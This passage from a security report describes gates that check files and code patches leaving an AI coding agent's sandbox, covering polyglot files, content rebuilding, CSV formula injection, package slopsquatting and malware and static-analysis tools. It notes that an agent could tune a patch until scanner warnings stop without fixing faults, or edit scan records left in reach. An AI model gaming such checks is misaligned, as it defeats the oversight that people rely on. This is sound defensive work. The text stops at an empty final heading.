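Even a matching hash covers only a file's own contents, and the file can refer to material elsewhere. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) gives the example of a build step that refers to a branch of someone else's repository, so each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time. Plugins that connect the agent to an outside server have a similar weakness, since the server's owner can change its answers without any new code to review. A patch that adds a reference to outside material can pass every filter and cause harm a month later. The gate should require references to exact versions, and the company can keep its own copies of the material.

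Scan results need the same kind of link to the code. One of Anthropic's code scanners for Claude Code records which commit it examined and whether the scan included uncommitted changes. If the code is not under version control, the scanner writes "UNVERSIONED" instead. A gate could refuse any patch whose scan has that label. But the scanner saves its record in the project folder, where an agent may be able to edit it, so the gate should run the scan itself and keep the record elsewhere.

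### The NCSC's pipeline

The NCSC's spring 2026 guidance applies this approach to the whole journey of the data, describing a pipeline of functions instead of a single appliance. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* explains that each of the 13 principles in the older guidance described a protection that a cross-domain solution should provide against a particular type of attack. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that six new design principles replace them and that the NCSC no longer recommends the old set for new end-to-end architectures. The old principles are still used in product assurance for now. According to Digital Watch, the NCSC is also withdrawing its earlier design patterns for importing and exporting data and has promised new templates.

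To find gaps in a single appliance, a designer asks whether it has the right protections, but for a pipeline the designer also has to ask what each component assumes about the data and which earlier component made that assumption true. In the invoice example, the accounting system assumes that every total in the CSV file is a number. The filter that enforces the fixed columns makes this true, but only if nobody can edit the file between that filter and the accounting system.

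A pipeline gives the designer more freedom than an appliance but has more connections to get wrong. Several teams may run parts of it, and each may believe that another team does a particular check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre allows security functions to sit in several components or in neighbouring systems. It also warns that a leak into one system may spread to any others connected to it. The invoice company's pipeline diagram should therefore include both the finance manager's shared drive and the office assistant that searches it.

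### Ordinary cloud services and special hardware

A company can build most of this with ordinary cloud services. The main exception is a physical guarantee that data flows in only one direction.

| Feature | With ordinary cloud components | What special hardware adds |
|---|---|---|
| Block by default | Network rules and storage permissions that deny everything not listed | Little, if the configuration is correct |
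| Protocol break | A program that receives the whole file, closes the connection and sends the content over a new one | Separation that does not depend on the same network software |
| One-way flow | Permission to write to a storage area but not to read from it | A link that cannot carry data back |
| Linear chain | A separate storage area between each pair of filters, with access only for those two | Fixed connections that an administrator cannot change remotely |
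| Independent filters | Products with different code and libraries, on separate machines | Separate processors and operating systems |
| Blocking on failure | A release program that needs a recorded pass from every filter | Little |
| Release of the inspected bytes | Storage that forbids changes, and hashes checked on arrival | Protected storage for the keys that sign the records |
| Separate paths | Different accounts, machines and filters for import and export | Physically separate links |

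Write-only permission in the cloud is weaker than a diode because the network underneath still carries traffic both ways. The storage service acknowledges each upload and may return error messages. These replies are harmless for many uses, but a patient attacker could exploit them as a channel.

The NIST control in Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement* requires a logical or physical mechanism that enforces the policy between connected domains. If the mechanism is logical, meaning that the policy is enforced by software and configuration, the organisation should avoid creating any logical path around it. If it is physical, the isolation may have to be strong enough to rule out hidden logical channels.

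Products for high-risk networks do more of the work in hardware. Becrypt (2026), a British manufacturer, describes an appliance with a hardware module between two server processors, one for each side. The module enforces one-way flow on the import and export paths and performs the protocol break. Becrypt argues that this protects the high side from flaws in network software that can affect commercial firewalls. Becrypt has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound, because a firewall has to run complicated network software on untrusted traffic.

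Hardware of this kind makes sense where a successful attack would do great damage and a capable attacker is likely to try. The NCSC has in mind attackers who can find or buy unknown flaws and use several in sequence. Ginter reports in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* that the NCSC and its partners include cross-domain solutions and one-way hardware in their advice for medium-sized and large industrial sites.

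The invoice company has less at stake and can use cloud storage. The agent uploads its three files to an intake area and has no other permissions there. Each filter reads from one area and writes to the next, and a small release program checks the hashes and delivers the files. The filters have no internet access, so a file that takes over a filter cannot use it to send the invoices elsewhere.

The weakest part of this design is the administrator's account. Anyone who controls it can add a permission that bypasses every filter, and a well-meaning employee might do this when a deadline is close. The company should keep the gate in a separate cloud account from the one where developers run agents, require two people to approve changes to the gate's permissions, and send an alert whenever they change. No credential for the gate's account should ever enter the sandbox.

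## Checking and rebuilding documents and data files

A filter for documents can search each file for anything harmful and release the rest unchanged, or it can extract the content the recipient needs and write it into a new file. Building a new file is generally safer because the filter can leave an attack behind without recognising it, but the new file may lack something the recipient wanted. Either way, the gate first has to identify the file's type.

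### Identifying the file type

A file's type determines which filters it goes through. Its name is poor evidence of its type, since the agent chose the name. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, includes a check that the extension is on a permitted list and a separate check of the header, the bytes at the start of a file that usually identify its format.

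A file's header may not be enough to identify its type. A modern Word document is a ZIP archive that contains pictures and several files of XML, a text format in which labels mark each part. Its header looks like any other ZIP archive's, so the gate has to check the archive's contents to confirm that it is a Word document.

Polyglots, which are files valid in two or more formats, are a harder problem. The same file may open as a picture in one program and run as a script in another. Many formats allow bytes that their programs ignore, such as comments or anything after the end of a picture, and a second file can occupy that space. If the gate identifies only the picture, it applies only the picture filters, and nothing examines the script.

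In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public threat reports and found 15 attacks that relied on polyglots. One spread IcedID, a common type of banking malware, and another came from the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. They also describe an earlier test by Bridges and colleagues, in which four leading commercial detection tools missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG pictures and Java programs. They think the tools most likely identified the files as pictures and never analysed the programs.

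Koch and colleagues combined harmless files into 32 types of polyglot and tested five existing identification tools on 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files. They scored each tool by F1, which combines the share of polyglots the tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Task | Best existing tool | PolyConv, the researchers' own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a file is a polyglot | 93.32% | 99.20% |
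| Naming every format in a file | 83.74% | 99.47% |

The existing tools raised few false alarms but missed many polyglots.

These scores are less informative for a gate than they look. About 96% of the test files were polyglots, so a program that called every file a polyglot would have an F1 score of about 97.7%. At a company's gate, almost every file is ordinary, so false alarms matter much more. PolyConv's F1 score of 99.20% alone would be consistent with false alarms on up to a third of the ordinary test files, although its other results suggest a far lower rate. The researchers also did not study polyglots built from Word documents, and they warn that PolyConv may do worse on formats it wasn't trained on.

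The invoice company can avoid relying on a general detector because it knows which file types to expect. Its filter can try to read the report as a Word document and refuse it if any bytes are left over. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions*, from the security company Everfox, describes a related approach. Its appliance tries the parsers (programs that work out a file's structure) for the permitted types and drops a file that none of them can read. Everfox argues that successful parsing reliably identifies the type, but a polyglot can also parse successfully if the format tolerates extra bytes. The appliance is still protected because it builds a new file from the parsed content, without the extra bytes.

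### Opening archives and embedded files

GCSB recommends extracting an archive's contents and giving each file the same checks it would get on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate also applies this to files embedded in documents, and to any files inside those.

The embedded file most likely to cause trouble in the invoice company's Word report is the spreadsheet behind the chart, which Word can store so that people can edit the chart later. The release table requires charts to be pictures, so the filter should draw the chart as a picture and leave out the spreadsheet.

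Nested archives can also exhaust the gate's resources. If every archive contains ten more, the fifth level down has 100,000. Even a single archive can expand to thousands of times its size. GCSB's remedy is to limit processing, memory and disk space. If an archive exceeds those limits, the gate stops the inspection, blocks the file and alerts an administrator. The invoice company can be stricter, because a Word report doesn't need to contain another archive.

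XML has a similar weakness. An XML file can define short names for longer pieces of text and build new names from earlier ones, so a few lines may expand until the parser runs out of memory. It can also refer to an outside file or address, which the parser may fetch. Salesforce's *Handle Specialized Data Formats Carefully*, a guide for developers, advises leaving both features off and warns against enabling them to get around a parsing problem. A filter for Word documents needs the same settings because .docx files contain XML.

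Encryption hides a file's content from a filter, but a recipient with the password can still open it. The IcedID attack that Koch and colleagues describe began with a password-protected ZIP file attached to an email. GCSB recommends decrypting content for inspection and blocking anything the gate cannot inspect. Some organisations let encrypted files through and decrypt them later, but they then have to run all the filters at that point. The invoice company's agent has no reason to encrypt its report, so the gate can refuse encrypted files. If the report needs protection on its way to the supplier, the gate can encrypt it after the last check.

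### Checking the structure

Once the filter has opened a file, it can compare the contents with a schema, a precise description of which elements a file may contain, where they may appear and what values they may have. GCSB gives simple examples, such as requiring numeric fields to contain only numbers and limiting the length of text.

The schema should be narrower than the format's official specification, because a valid file can still be dangerous. For example, a valid Word document may contain links to outside content that Word loads when it opens the file. The finance manager's report needs only headings, paragraphs, tables and pictures, so its schema should permit nothing else.

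The polyglot in the IcedID attack was partly a compiled help file, a Windows format for software manuals whose pages can run commands. A list of forbidden features could easily have missed it by blocking programs and macros but treating help files as ordinary documents. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus warns against treating even a document's metadata (its descriptive details) as harmless, because some program will eventually process it, if only to display it. His example is Log4Shell, a flaw that made some programs run an attacker's code when they recorded a piece of text in a log.

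Bratus's advice comes from Safe Documents, or SafeDocs, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Safe Documents*, the programme aimed to develop reliable parsers for existing formats and to reduce those formats to safe, unambiguous subsets. Bratus recommends writing a machine-readable description of a format, down to its individual bytes, and generating the parser automatically from it. The parser should reject any deviation from the description.

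The description also has to cover how parts of the file relate to one another. Suppose a file gives the length of a section as 40 bytes, but the section contains 60. One program may read 40 bytes and another all 60. Checking that the length is a number will not catch this, because the error is that the length doesn't match the content. Bratus would check all such relationships before any other program uses the data, since a later check may come too late.

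Programs can read the same file differently, which lets an attacker show the filter one version and the recipient another. For example, a .docx file is a ZIP archive, which may contain two entries with the same name. If the filter reads one entry and Word opens the other, the filter may approve a harmless paragraph while Word displays something else. The remedy is to reject files with duplicate or contradictory data and to rebuild accepted files from only the content the filter read.

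Comparing hashes does not solve the problem, because the bytes may not change. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which Popescu used a file that was both a PDF and a TIFF picture. The victim opened the PDF, saw a request for a bank transfer and signed it. The attacker then changed only the file's extension, so the bank's software opened the file as a picture showing a much larger amount, and the digital signature was still valid. A gate therefore has to lock the file's type and name as well as its contents when it approves a release.

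Several public tools help people write schemas. DFDL, the Data Format Description Language, is a standard way to describe text and binary formats so that one general program can read them. Smooks (2021), an open-source project for processing data, proposes using DFDL for verification in a cross-domain solution. Its design sends valid data to the destination and everything else to a separate channel, and processes large files piece by piece. Open source code lets outsiders evaluate the filter. SafeDocs produced several tools for generating parsers, including Hammer, which needs little besides standard C software, and DaeDaLus, which produces parsers that avoid common memory errors. It also produced a detailed model of the PDF format and a collection of about eight million real PDFs for testing.

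The NSA has published guidance on inspecting and sanitizing some formats, with recommendations for how a filter should handle the risks of each feature. This guidance helps a company that has to accept a complicated format, but turning it into a complete set of checks takes a lot of work. The invoice company could write a full schema for its CSV file in an afternoon, but it couldn't write one for Word, so it needs a simpler version of the report to check.

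### Converting first and verifying afterwards

The gate can get this simpler version by separating the work of understanding a Word document from the work of approving its contents:

1. A converter opens the agent's report and extracts the headings, paragraphs, tables and pictures.
2. It writes them to a simple intermediate file as a sequence of items. Each item has a type, a length and its content.
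3. A separate verifier checks that every item has one of the four permitted types, the correct length and only permitted characters or picture data.
4. A builder puts the verified items into a new Word document based on the company's own template.
5. A final check confirms that the new document contains only the expected parts and that its text and figures match the verified items.

The main verification comes after the conversion because the converter is the component most likely to go wrong. It has to handle anything an agent might put in a Word document, and a malicious file might take it over. Because the verifier checks the converter's output, even a compromised converter can pass on only items that fit the simple format.

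Conversion can also make a harmless-looking file dangerous. In the Lazarus attack, a macro in a Word document converted a PNG picture to another picture format. This decompressed the picture's data and produced a polyglot that Windows could run as a script. A type check on the original PNG would have found an ordinary picture. The attackers did the conversion themselves, but a gate that converts pictures should still check the file type again afterwards.

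A simple format can be checked with more confidence because there is less to check and the parts do not affect one another. In a Word document, a paragraph's meaning can depend on a style defined in one file and a link defined in another. If any of a format's optional features can affect the others, four features give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million (2²⁰). In the intermediate format, the verifier can check each item on its own, and a programmer can read the whole verifier in one sitting.

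techUK (2024) calls a device that does this a data break. Complex data becomes simple and then complex again, and only the simple checks are critical to security. Everfox's appliance performs these checks in hardware logic, and the machine that builds the new file receives only data that has passed. The appliance removes any embedded content that it cannot extract and transform.

This protects the recipient from malformed data, but the content can still be wrong. A compromised or faulty converter could change a total from 1,000 to 9,000, and the verifier would accept it as a correctly formed number. The builder could make similar mistakes. For important figures, the company should have a second program extract the numbers from the agent's original report and compare them with those in the rebuilt one.

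Wrapping a complex file in a simple package does not convert it. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a supplier's guide, explains that some UK departments wrapped complex files to move them through a gateway and unwrapped them on the other side. The unwrapped files were as complex as before, and the departments still had to verify them and remove any active code. The guide contrasts this with the NCSC's earlier import pattern, which converted complex files to simple ones and checked both their structure and their meaning.

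GCSB considers conversion to another format safer than sanitisation, which removes suspicious parts and leaves the rest of the file as it was. Its examples include converting Word to PDF, PowerPoint to a series of pictures and Excel to CSV. It recommends sanitisation where conversion isn't suitable. For systems that need high assurance, Bratus rejects scanning for known bad sequences and correcting them. Attackers can get around such corrections or use them to turn harmless input into harmful input. For instance, deleting a forbidden word can join the characters on either side of it into the same word.

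The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A filter avoids most of what Bratus objects to if it reads the whole document, keeps what the schema permits and writes a new file, but not if it deletes a script from the middle of a PDF and keeps every other byte. Suppliers use similar names for both kinds of filter, so buyers may have trouble telling them apart. Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025), for example, distinguishes ordinary content disarm and reconstruction from an "advanced" form that extracts known good content. The invoice company should ask a supplier what happens to an element that the product does not recognise. If the element stays in the file, the product is working from a list of forbidden things.

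### Scanning, test runs, rebuilding and flattening

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) means taking a file apart, keeping only permitted elements and building a new file from them. The steps above are a strict version of CDR. The main alternatives are scanning the file for patterns from known malware (signatures), running it in an isolated test environment to see what it does, and converting each page to an image.

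| Method | What it stops or removes | What it misses | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanning | Files that match known malware | New or altered attacks, files of a misidentified type, leaks | Nothing, apart from good files that it wrongly blocks |
| Running in a test environment | Files that misbehave during the test | Actions that wait for a date, a click or a different version of the program; most leaks | Nothing, but it delays the file |
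| CDR | Macros, scripts, unknown parts, surplus bytes and usually metadata | False or secret information in permitted text, tables and pictures | Live charts, some formatting and existing digital signatures |
| Flattening to a picture | All active content and everything beneath the visible page | Visible secrets, misleading text, data hidden in the pixels | Editing, searching, working links and access for screen readers |

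An agent writes a new file each time, so its file is less likely to match known malware than one that criminals have sent to thousands of people. Scanning takes few resources, though, and still catches known malware that the agent has copied from elsewhere. GCSB recommends using several scanning engines. Opening the file on a test machine can catch an unfamiliar attack, but only if the machine resembles the recipient's computer closely enough to trigger it. The Australian Signals Directorate prefers to convert the file to another format where possible, because this neutralises harmful content without needing to detect it.

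Rebuilding also prevents some leaks that scanning would miss. A Word document may contain comments, earlier authors' names and text deleted while Word was tracking changes. A converter that extracts only the current, visible text omits all of these. It would still let through a supplier's prices in a visible table, because tables are permitted.

The best method depends on what the recipient will do with the file. The finance manager may want to edit the report, so a rebuilt Word document is suitable. The supplier only needs to read its version, so the company could convert each page to a picture. This would make the report harder to search and exclude people who use screen readers. Adding a text layer to the pictures solves both problems, but the gate should generate the layer itself, because an agent could supply text that differs from what the page shows.

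*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes stricter treatment of manuscripts submitted to journals. Its software reduces Word and PDF files to plain text or Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). If a text layer does not match the visible page, the software flags the file for a person to inspect, because the mismatch may indicate tampering. It also logs what it removed and from where. An export gate could use a similar log to investigate agents whose files repeatedly contain hidden text.

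### How well rebuilding performs

Koch and colleagues built ImSan, a small CDR tool for pictures. It opens a picture with a standard imaging library and writes the visible content to a new file without metadata. They ran it on 392 randomly chosen picture polyglots and inspected the results by hand instead of using their own detector. ImSan had removed the second file from all 392. Their handwritten detection rules found only 82.08% of polyglots. They did not test commercial CDR products or polyglots that don't involve pictures.

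The results for commercial products look just as good. OPSWAT (2026), which makes Deep CDR, announced in September that the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives had tested the product with more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats. The cases included macros, embedded programs and nested archives, and Deep CDR passed them all. OPSWAT also reports perfect protection scores from two earlier laboratory tests. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes one of them, in which the testers hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives.

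Even if the 300 cases were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate of about 1%, because a product with that rate would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The small number of cases per format is a greater limitation. The 300 cases cover 50 formats, an average of six each, and a product that failed on 39% of attacks in one format would still pass six out of six about 5% of the time. A company that exports only Word documents would learn more from a few hundred Word files than from a broad test.

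Attackers also choose their methods after studying the defences, so no sample of past attacks can represent future ones. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), a separate test of anti-malware products against 212 threats, warns that a product that scores 100% will not always protect against every threat. OPSWAT's announcement specifies that Deep CDR passed "under the tested configuration", and a customer who permits more features may get a different result.

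The tests show that a good CDR product reliably removes common kinds of active content, which is more than most companies' email filters do. The tests are weaker evidence of how it would handle an unusual polyglot file or an agent that has tried many variations.

AV-Comparatives also tested whether the rebuilt files were still useful, and SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction Validation Report* (2024) analyzes this too. In *Automating Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Testing with OPSWAT Visual Comparison*, published on OPSWAT's own website, Ngo acknowledges that usability is a significant concern for users. If rebuilt reports often lose a table, staff will look for a way around the gate. Before buying a product, the invoice company should run a few dozen of its past reports through it and compare every figure and table with the original.

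### Formulas in the CSV file

A CSV file has no macros, pictures or embedded files, only rows of text with commas between the values. Because the format has no way to mark a cell as text, a spreadsheet program has to infer the cell's type from its contents, and it will usually treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. A plus, minus or at sign can have the same effect. Depending on the program and its settings, a formula may fetch outside content or send data from other cells to an outside address. This can happen without any harmful intention by the agent, which could copy the text from an invoice where a supplier had put it.

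A common precaution is to put an apostrophe or similar character in front of any cell that starts with one of these signs. Salesforce's guide also tells developers to sanitise CSV output. However, the accounting system may treat the apostrophe as part of the value. A credit note for −125.50 starts with a minus sign, so the filter would turn the amount into text, and the system might reject the row or leave it out of the total.

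The fixed columns in the release table avoid this, because the filter can check the whole cell against the type its column requires:

| Column | Rule | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | Four digits, a hyphen and a number from 01 to 12 | 2026-11 | November |
| Supplier number | Six digits that appear in the company's supplier list | 004217 | @004217 |
| Total | An optional minus sign, one to nine digits, a point and two more digits | -125.50 | =1+1 |

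The last refused example is a harmless sum, because the filter refuses formulas without checking whether they are dangerous. If any cell fails, the gate holds the whole file, since dropping one row would make the monthly totals wrong.

The filter then checks the relationships between cells. Each supplier should appear only once a month, and the totals should agree with the company's own record of the invoices. The agent must not be able to change that record, because it could then make the same mistake in both places.

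Finally, the gate writes a new CSV file from the checked values, using its own separators and line endings, because programs also interpret CSV differently. In much of Europe, spreadsheets separate values with semicolons and use a comma as the decimal mark. One program may read 1.250 as one and a quarter and another as one thousand two hundred and fifty. The rule of exactly two decimal places removes this ambiguity from the file, but the company must still set the accounting system to read the point as a decimal mark.

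An employee who opens the file in a spreadsheet can undo some of this work. Spreadsheet programs often drop leading zeros, so supplier number 004217 becomes 4217. If the employee saves the file and loads it into the accounting system, the payments may go to the wrong account or the import may fail. The accounting system should therefore take its copy directly from the gate and check its hash, and the employee should get a separate copy to look at.

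The rules become harder to write if someone asks for supplier names, because a name can contain almost anything, including a plus sign at the start. The safest solution is for the gate to look up each name by supplier number in the company's own list, so that the agent never provides the text. Somebody still has to check that list for names that a spreadsheet would read as formulas. For free text such as comments, the company could use an Excel file, which can mark a cell as text. But Excel is a much more complicated format, so the company would have to convert, verify and rebuild that file as it does the Word report.

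## Checking code, which cannot be reduced to plain data

GCSB requires New Zealand agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering a classified domain, and advises blocking them at every other gateway. The invoice company can follow this rule for its Word report and CSV file, since neither needs to run, but not for the patch, which is meant to change what a program does.

GCSB recommends an accountable process for making exceptions for blocked file types that have a valid use, and it requires suspicious data to be held until a trusted source other than the originator approves it. A company that exports code can treat every patch as an exception under these rules, so the agent can never approve its own work.

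The company also has to recognise code. Source code is plain text, so a filter that looks for macros and compiled programs may let it through as harmless.

### Why disarming fails

A rebuilt document keeps its words and pictures, but a program is useful for what it does, so it can't be reduced to plain data in the same way. A filter could delete every network request from the patch, but this would break an invoice reader that downloads exchange rates. The program could also still miscalculate the totals or delete the invoices.

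The alternative is to leave the program's behaviour unchanged and judge whether it is harmful. No procedure can do this for every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will send the invoices to an outsider. Someone could then write a program that performs any chosen calculation and then sends the invoices to an outsider. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so such a checker cannot exist.

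Despite the proof, a checker can still be right about many particular programs, and most patches are much simpler than the programs the proof relies on. A more common difficulty is that the same code can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gap between capability and intent. A function that starts another program may run an ordinary build step or give an attacker remote control of the machine, and the line that calls it can look the same in both cases.

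The company can still choose which mistakes the gate makes. The gate can refuse any patch it cannot analyse, including compiled programs and deliberately scrambled code, though it will then sometimes refuse harmless work. The company can also reduce how much code has to leave the sandbox. If the totals are wrong because a supplier rearranged the columns in its invoices, the program could read the column order from a data file. The agent would then export a few values that the gate can check against a schema.

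### How coding products deliver patches

Coding agents that run in the cloud commonly deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people can review before merging it into the main version of the code. OpenAI says Codex can create pull requests, but a developer can also apply its changes to a local copy from an editor. A gate that checks only pull requests would miss changes applied locally.

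Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes tighter limits for GitHub's own coding agent. Copilot can push changes only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and its pull requests start as drafts. Someone with write permission, other than the person who requested the work, must approve them before GitHub runs any automated jobs on them.

These jobs, called workflows, build and test the project and may have access to its passwords, so GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Waiting for approval slows the work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators skip the approval. GitHub warns that this may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository.

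Copilot also checks its work before asking for a review. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) lists the project's own tests, a search for known security flaws in dependencies, a search for secrets, a CodeQL scan for security flaws in the source code, and an AI review. If these find a problem, Copilot tries to fix it. GitHub has also run the security scans on code from Claude and Codex agents since June 2026, according to *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

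These checks improve the code, but they are less reliable for deciding whether it may leave the sandbox. An agent that sees the results can revise its patch until the warnings stop without fixing the underlying fault. Administrators can also switch checks off. The invoice company should run its own checks on the finished patch, with settings the agent cannot read or change.

### Limiting which files may change

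The gate starts by applying the patch to a clean copy of the repository, without running anything, and listing every file that differs from the original. This shows where each change ends up, which the names written in the patch may not. The gate then compares the list with rules such as these:

| Files | What acts on them | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source files of the invoice reader | Build server, then anyone who runs the program | Continue to the other checks |
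| Tests | Build server | Accept new tests; a person approves changes and deletions |
| Build scripts | Build server | A person approves every change |
| List of dependencies | Package installer | Continue only if the gate can resolve every package |
| Workflow files | Build service, possibly with access to passwords | Refuse |
| Settings for editors, Git and coding agents | Programs on developers' machines | Refuse |
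| Links, compiled programs and everything else | Various | Refuse |

Build, test and editor settings need separate rules because they can run code before anyone uses the patched program, as the Pillar findings showed. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds workflow files. The invoice company can refuse such changes, since correcting a sum should not require a new workflow.

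Rules can conflict when a settings file sits inside a permitted source folder. According to Plaskett, Claude Code resolves similar conflicts in its permissions by first applying rules that deny an action, then rules that require the user's approval, then rules that allow it. If the gate uses the same order, a broad permission for a folder can't override a specific ban.

A patch that passes this check changes only the permitted files, but those files may still contain anything. The invoice reader has access to every invoice when it runs, so one new line in an ordinary source file could send them all to a stranger.

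### Resolving new dependencies

Most programs rely on packages written by other people, and a patch can add another with a single line. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that installing the average package from npm, the main public library for JavaScript, means implicitly trusting 79 others. The gate therefore has to resolve the dependencies by working out the exact package and version the installer would fetch for each name, including the dependencies of dependencies. It then compares the complete lists from before and after the patch.

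Sometimes the package does not exist, because language models can invent plausible names. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package, a practice known as slopsquatting. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the public libraries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of invented packages. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several products.

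Few people seem to be exploiting this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, people registered 25 within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, although he did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. He tested models released between October 2025 and March 2026, without tools, so a newer agent that looks up packages before using them may make fewer mistakes.

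How often a model invents names also depends on the type of request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found invented names in up to 10% of cases for routine tasks, but in 40–73% for requests designed to provoke them. An attacker who can add text to the agent's input might therefore make an invented name more likely.

Raj and Sahu's first defence is to check whether the package exists. This catches a name that nobody has registered, but the installation would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes the check. The second defence is a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the name and the library's record of the package. A simpler option for the invoice company is to keep a list of approved packages and have a person confirm each addition from the project's own website.

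The gate should check the package names that the installer will use, because code can refer to a package by a different name. For instance, Python code imports opencv-python as "cv2". A gate that searched the public library for "cv2" could raise a false alarm, and a developer might respond by installing whatever package has that name.

Genuine packages can also turn malicious. In March 2026, attackers put code that stole cloud credentials into litellm, a popular Python package (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*). The package's name was correct and would have been on many approved lists. Approval should therefore cover one version and its hash. Waiting a few days before accepting new versions also gives others time to discover an attack.

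### Scanning packages for malware

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on npm packages. They ran most of the detectors on the full set of 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 popular, ordinary ones. The table shows five of the results, with false-alarm rates calculated from their figures.

| Detector | Method | Malicious packages caught | Ordinary packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
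| GuardDog | Rules, including ones that trace sensitive data to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | Language model that judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, running the package | Records what the package does | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| Packj, reading the code | Flags sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |

Packj catches almost everything because it flags capabilities, which most ordinary packages also have. IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, so the difference comes from how they use it. IntelGuard retrieves similar examples of known malware for comparison. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its earlier conclusions, and this led the model to dismiss many correct ones.

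As in the polyglot tests, the share of harmful files was unrealistically high, at nearly half. If one new dependency in 1,000 were malicious, IntelGuard would raise about 16 alarms per 1,000 packages, and only one would be real. Popular packages tend to cause more false alarms, so the true number of alarms may be lower. A small company that adds a few packages a month can investigate every alarm.

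A capable attacker could also learn what the detectors miss. GuardDog caught over 94% of packages that ran commands or sent data out, but only 7% of those that built new code while running. About 80% of the malware was undisguised, so the overall figures mostly measure performance against careless attackers. Results can also become outdated quickly. One machine-learning detector's score fell from 87% for packages from 2021 to 39% for those from 2023, as malware became simpler and harder to distinguish from ordinary code.

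Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on Python packages and found that the models caught most malware but often flagged safe packages. They recommend using the models only to choose packages for human review. Their detection test included just ten malicious packages, too few to estimate precisely what share of malware a model would miss.

Checking for install scripts is a cruder but useful test. npm automatically runs a package's install scripts during installation, with all the user's permissions, before the program uses the package. Guo and colleagues found such scripts in 81.6% of their malicious packages, compared with 2.2% of npm packages overall in earlier research they cite. A gate that held every new package with an install script would have stopped about four-fifths of this malware with few false alarms. Attackers could adapt by moving the harmful code into the package itself,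 where it would run later. The gate should still disable install scripts by default, since most packages work without them.

If the dependencies pass, the company knows which packages it will receive and that its detectors found nothing harmful in them, but the packages may still be unsafe.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Simple tools search for risky patterns, while more advanced ones follow data through the program, for example from a supplier's invoice to a database command. Following the data can reveal that a specially written invoice could alter the database.

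*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from the research literature and found that most focus on a few well-known kinds of flaw. The flaws they detect are rarely exploitable, and researchers have mostly tested the tools on collections of code too small to show how well they work.

Security tools that scan code often raise false alarms. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) found an average false-positive rate of 80.3% for tools that analyse Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. For four types of flaw, including buffer overflows, the tools produced no correct warnings. Earlier research reported lower false-positive rates for mature C and C++ tools, so tools for other languages may do better.

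AI-written code causes particular trouble. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) compared four tools on 3,700 snippets written by language models:

| Tool | Snippets flagged |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.1% |
| Bandit | 1.2% |
| Semgrep | 2.4% |
| Flawfinder | 30.5% |
| All four combined | 34.2% |
| The researchers' own method | 68.8% |

The combined figure equals the sum of the four separate ones, so the tools flagged almost entirely different snippets. This is partly because Bandit scans only Python and Flawfinder scans only C and C++. A second scanner provides redundancy only if it covers the same language as the first.

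The researchers' higher figure depends on their own definition of a violation, and short snippets may put CodeQL at a disadvantage because it is designed for whole projects. The types of flaw that the tools missed are more informative. None of the tools caught any case in which code let users bypass a login or permission check, and they found only 44 of 651 passwords written into the code. A warning also doesn't prove that code is flawed. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) cites research in which Semgrep's and CodeQL's verdicts on AI-written code frequently differed from those of human experts.

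The invoice company can make static analysis more useful by running it on the repository before and after the patch and looking only at new warnings. It should search for passwords separately, since it knows which ones the sandbox contained. A patch with no new warnings adds none of the patterns the tool can detect, but it may still add up the wrong column or omit a permission check, because the tool has no rule describing what the company wanted.

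### Building and testing on a disposable machine

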